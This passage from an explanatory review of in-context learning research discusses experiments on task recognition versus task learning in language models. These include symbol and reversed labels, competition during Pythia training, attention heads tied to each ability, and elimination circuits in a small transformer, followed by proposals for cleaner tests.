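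Accuracy with arbitrary symbols depended on model size and the number of examples. Small models mostly did worse with symbols than with random labels, and extra examples didn't help them. The largest models with 32 examples did much better with symbols than with random labels. With only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the correct words. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

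Learned priors about labels can't explain the results with symbols, because the researchers reassigned the symbols for every prompt. The results with random labels don't show that the model identified the task from the examples, because those prompts also contained wording such as "The sentiment is" or "Is this hate speech?", which could have been enough for the model to identify it. The prompts with symbols had no such wording, so the two conditions differed in more than their labels.

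### Do recognition and learning compete during training?

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both abilities through training in six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and five models from other families. At 17 checkpoints of each model, they measured accuracy with random labels to test recognition and with symbols to test learning.

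They counted an interval between checkpoints as competition if one score rose, the other fell, and both changed by more than one percentage point. The intensity of competition is the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise. If accuracy with random labels rises by 4 points while accuracy with symbols falls by 2, the intensity is 0.5.

Every model Wang, Tang and colleagues examined had some intervals of competition, and in a few models these made up more than half of training. Models with more intense competition tended to have lower few-shot accuracy at the end of training (a correlation of −0.59). In the Pythia family, competition was generally less intense in larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models have room to develop both abilities without one displacing the other.

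The evidence for competition is weaker than it looks, because two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random will move in opposite directions about half the time. The amount of competition also depended heavily on checkpoint spacing. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 12.5% with 8 intermediate checkpoints to 37.5% with 16 and 53% with 32. Wang, Tang and colleagues concluded that competition appears at any spacing, but a change this large could just as well come from noise.

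They also combined predictions from two Pythia-1B checkpoints, the best at recognition and the best at learning. The combination averaged 56.3% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the final model and 51.7% for Pythia-12B. This shows that the two kinds of prompt elicit complementary information. It is weaker evidence about competition, because combining two randomly chosen checkpoints in the same way gave 52.7%.

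The checkpoints were evenly spaced, roughly 9,000 steps apart in Pythia. Copying appears at around step 1,000, so this experiment can't show whether recognition came first.

### Reversed labels

If labels get their meaning from training, models should struggle to follow a prompt that reverses them. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested this on eight classification tasks with eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that none of the models learned a coherent reversed classifier from up to eight examples.

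The main measure behind this conclusion, the "semantic override rate", can't support it. It counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label. Those labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the reversal perfectly.

A more useful figure is how often the model gave the answer that the examples called for. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples:

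| Task | Accuracy without examples | Answers that followed the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 51.6% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2% | 55.3% |
| Hate speech | 66.4% | 46.3% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 20.8% |

Without examples, the model would have agreed with the reversed labels on less than 10% of the film reviews. Eight reversed examples raised this to about half, which is a large effect, but the model still didn't follow the new mapping reliably. The effect was also still growing. One reversed example lowered ordinary accuracy on these reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The prompts also made the reversal harder to follow, because they began by telling the model to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG.

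Wang, Tse and Zhu found that the seven smaller models they tested also moved towards reversed labels, and that most moved further with more examples. But they measured the gain over having no examples, which can be misleading. A model that is right 80% of the time on a two-label task starts at 20% on the reversed version. If the examples merely confused it into guessing at random, its score would rise to 50%, a gain of 30 points.

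The Bayesian account predicts that enough examples should eventually overcome a prior:

log odds of the reversed task = log prior odds + evidence from the examples

Suppose the reversed task starts at odds of one to a million. With the probabilities in the film-review example, each reversed label multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. An ideal reasoner would favour the reversed task after five examples. Real models seem to give later examples less weight. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted models' behaviour well by letting the evidence grow as N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. If α were 0.5, the switch would take about 22 examples, and after eight the reversed task would have a probability of only 0.4%.

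Bigelow and colleagues mainly studied questions about a model's personality, but they also tested financial news with its three sentiment labels rearranged. A model with 7 to 9 billion parameters learned the new labels when the prompt contained many more than eight examples, so the failure that Krishna Kumar found is not a fixed limit for models of this size. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues had found that only the largest models of the time could follow reversed labels. None of the 2025 tests used a model above 12 billion parameters, so they don't show how many examples the much larger models of 2026 would need.

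### Separate heads for the label set and the choice

The hypothesis also predicts that disabling the parts of a model that perform the first step would make it answer with irrelevant words, while disabling those that perform the second would make it choose the wrong label from the right set.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) found heads that fit this description. It scored each head using the vectors that turn the model's running vector into logits for the label words. A head gets a high recognition score if much of its output lies in the subspace these vectors span, and a high learning score if its output within that subspace favours the correct label over the others.

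They tested the heads on seven datasets with eight examples per prompt. Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads in Llama-3-8B reduced the share of answers that came from the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the model still usually answered with a label from the set but chose the wrong one more often.

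Experiments with altered prompts supported the division between recognition heads and learning heads. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which destroyed any useful pairing with the labels, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference, but disabling the recognition heads still hurt performance badly. The pattern reversed when the labels were arbitrary symbols.

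Recognition heads also seem to provide what a model would otherwise get from examples. Adding their typical output to a prompt without examples raised accuracy to about the few-shot level. The learning heads' output helped less with classification but more when the model had to write a favourable or unfavourable review.

Copying may be involved in the first step. The recognition heads attended strongly to the labels in the examples, and they overlapped with induction heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. Disabling induction heads mostly stopped the model from answering with a permitted label. Induction heads might make the label words available, while other heads determine which one the model outputs.

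There is some evidence against this. Disabling recognition heads had little effect when the labels were arbitrary symbols, but it should have mattered just as much if these heads simply copied labels from the prompt. They may instead respond to the meaning of familiar labels. Yang, Cho and Inoue also disabled induction heads without sparing those that were recognition heads too, so the damage could come from losing recognition rather than induction. The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads raises the same problem.

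Classification may rely on different heads from the knowledge tasks used in many earlier experiments. In most of the models that Wang, Tse and Zhu examined, the top function-vector heads for classification differed from those for tasks such as naming capitals. The function-vector heads also had less effect on classification. Evidence about how a model names a capital may therefore be of little use in explaining how it labels a review.

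### Classification when the answer is not in the prompt

The match-and-copy tasks in earlier sections put the right label in the prompt. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, removed the matching example. Their two-layer transformer had to classify 64 kinds of item with 32 possible labels under three tasks, each of which assigned labels to the items in its own way. Every prompt showed four labelled items from one task and then a different item to classify. With just two tasks and a few items, the stored labels might look like this:

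| | Item P | Item Q | Item R | Item X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Task 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

In the prompt "P 5, R 2, X", the pairs show that this is task 1, so the answer is 3. That label isn't in the prompt, so the model has to identify the task from the examples and take the answer from its weights, as the hypothesis describes.

With one attention head per layer, the model learned this in three phases:

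| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the examples | The new item attends to itself | The new item attends to itself | 30–40% |
| Uses the labels only | The new item attends to the example labels | The new item attends to itself | About 75% |
| Uses whole examples | Each label attends to the item before it | The new item attends to the example labels | 100% |

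In the first phase, the model has learned the item's label under each of the three tasks but can't identify which task applies. In the last phase, the first layer joins each item to its label and the second layer combines these pairs to identify the task. The first layer does the same job as a previous-token head, but the second layer doesn't copy a label from the prompt.

The middle phase is more surprising, because labels alone reveal part of the answer. Minegishi and colleagues worked out how in a simpler version with two tasks and a different label for every item. In the table above, X can only be 3 or 7. If 7 appears among the examples, it must belong to another item, so the answer is 3. This is elimination, the opposite of copying. For K items and four examples, their formula for the chance that elimination works simplifies to 4/(K − 1), and accuracy is therefore

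½ + 2/(K − 1)

The predicted accuracy is 79% with 8 items, 63% with 16 and 56% with 32. Models restricted to the middle phase's attention pattern closely matched these predictions.

The middle phase resembles task recognition because it uses the labels but not their pairings with the examples. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, accuracy rose during training at about the time this phase began. They suggest that similar circuits explain why random labels reduce language models' accuracy so little. The comparison is imperfect, because a language model that sees "positive" learns that "negative" is also a possible answer, whereas elimination rules answers out. In the main experiment, however, two items shared each label on average, so elimination was less reliable. The model may instead have learned which labels were more common in each task, which is closer to task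 recognition.

To check that the circuits caused the changes in accuracy, the researchers trained models that could use only one phase's attention patterns. Each model levelled off at the accuracy of that phase, and models given the final pattern from the start reached 100% accuracy in a single jump.

The phases depended on the data and architecture. With 128 or more kinds of item, the model went directly from ignoring the examples to using whole pairs. With 16 or more examples per prompt, the model made only one jump. Models with several heads improved smoothly because the heads developed different circuits at the same time, so the changes were visible in the attention patterns but not in accuracy.

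Minegishi and colleagues also looked for these patterns in GPT2-XL as it classified film reviews from two examples. Attention from labels to the preceding review was stronger in early layers, and attention from the final position to the labels was stronger in later ones. The small model's final circuit has the same order, but a model that copies labels from similar reviews could have it too. The researchers did not disable the heads to test whether GPT2-XL was copying.

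### What priors can explain

The small transformer shows that a model can classify without copying if it has already learned the tasks during training. It always had to choose among the same three tasks. A language model is in a similar position with a familiar task such as judging reviews, since it has already learned both the task and the usual labels.

Learned priors can't supply an arbitrary mapping, such as "@" for praise and "#" for complaints. The large models that succeeded with symbols in Pan and colleagues' tests must have taken the mapping from the examples, but we can't tell from their accuracy whether they copied labels from similar examples or inferred a rule.

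To test for priors alone, an experimenter can give every example the same label, so that there is no contrasting label to copy, and compare the model's response to two new inputs. Five favourable reviews, all labelled "positive", might come before either a complaint or more praise. For each, the experimenter computes

m = log p("negative") − log p("positive")

Any general tendency to repeat or avoid "positive" affects both values of m, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it. Suppose repetition lowers m by 2, while the model's knowledge of reviews raises it by 1.5 for the complaint and lowers it by 1.5 for the praise. Then m is −0.5 for the complaint and −3.5 for the praise. The model answers "positive" both times and scores zero on a target-excluded test, but the difference of 3 shows that it can distinguish the two reviews.

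Running the same comparison without examples would show how much the examples add. To test whether copying makes the label set available, an experimenter could state both labels in an instruction and then disable the induction heads, except any that are also recognition or function-vector heads. If copying only supplies the label words, the instruction should restore much of the lost performance. If the model still can't separate complaints from praise, the heads must contribute something else. Repeating the test with new symbols as labels would show whether the model can also learn a mapping that its weights don't contain.

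Running these comparisons at closely spaced checkpoints around the onset of copying would show which ability comes first. Existing experiments each cover part of this. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested random labels and symbols during training, but their checkpoints were too far apart. Şahin and colleagues used closer checkpoints and excluded the correct label, but their scores mixed classification with a tendency to repeat or avoid labels. Minegishi and colleagues followed the circuits closely, but in a small transformer trained only on artificial tasks.
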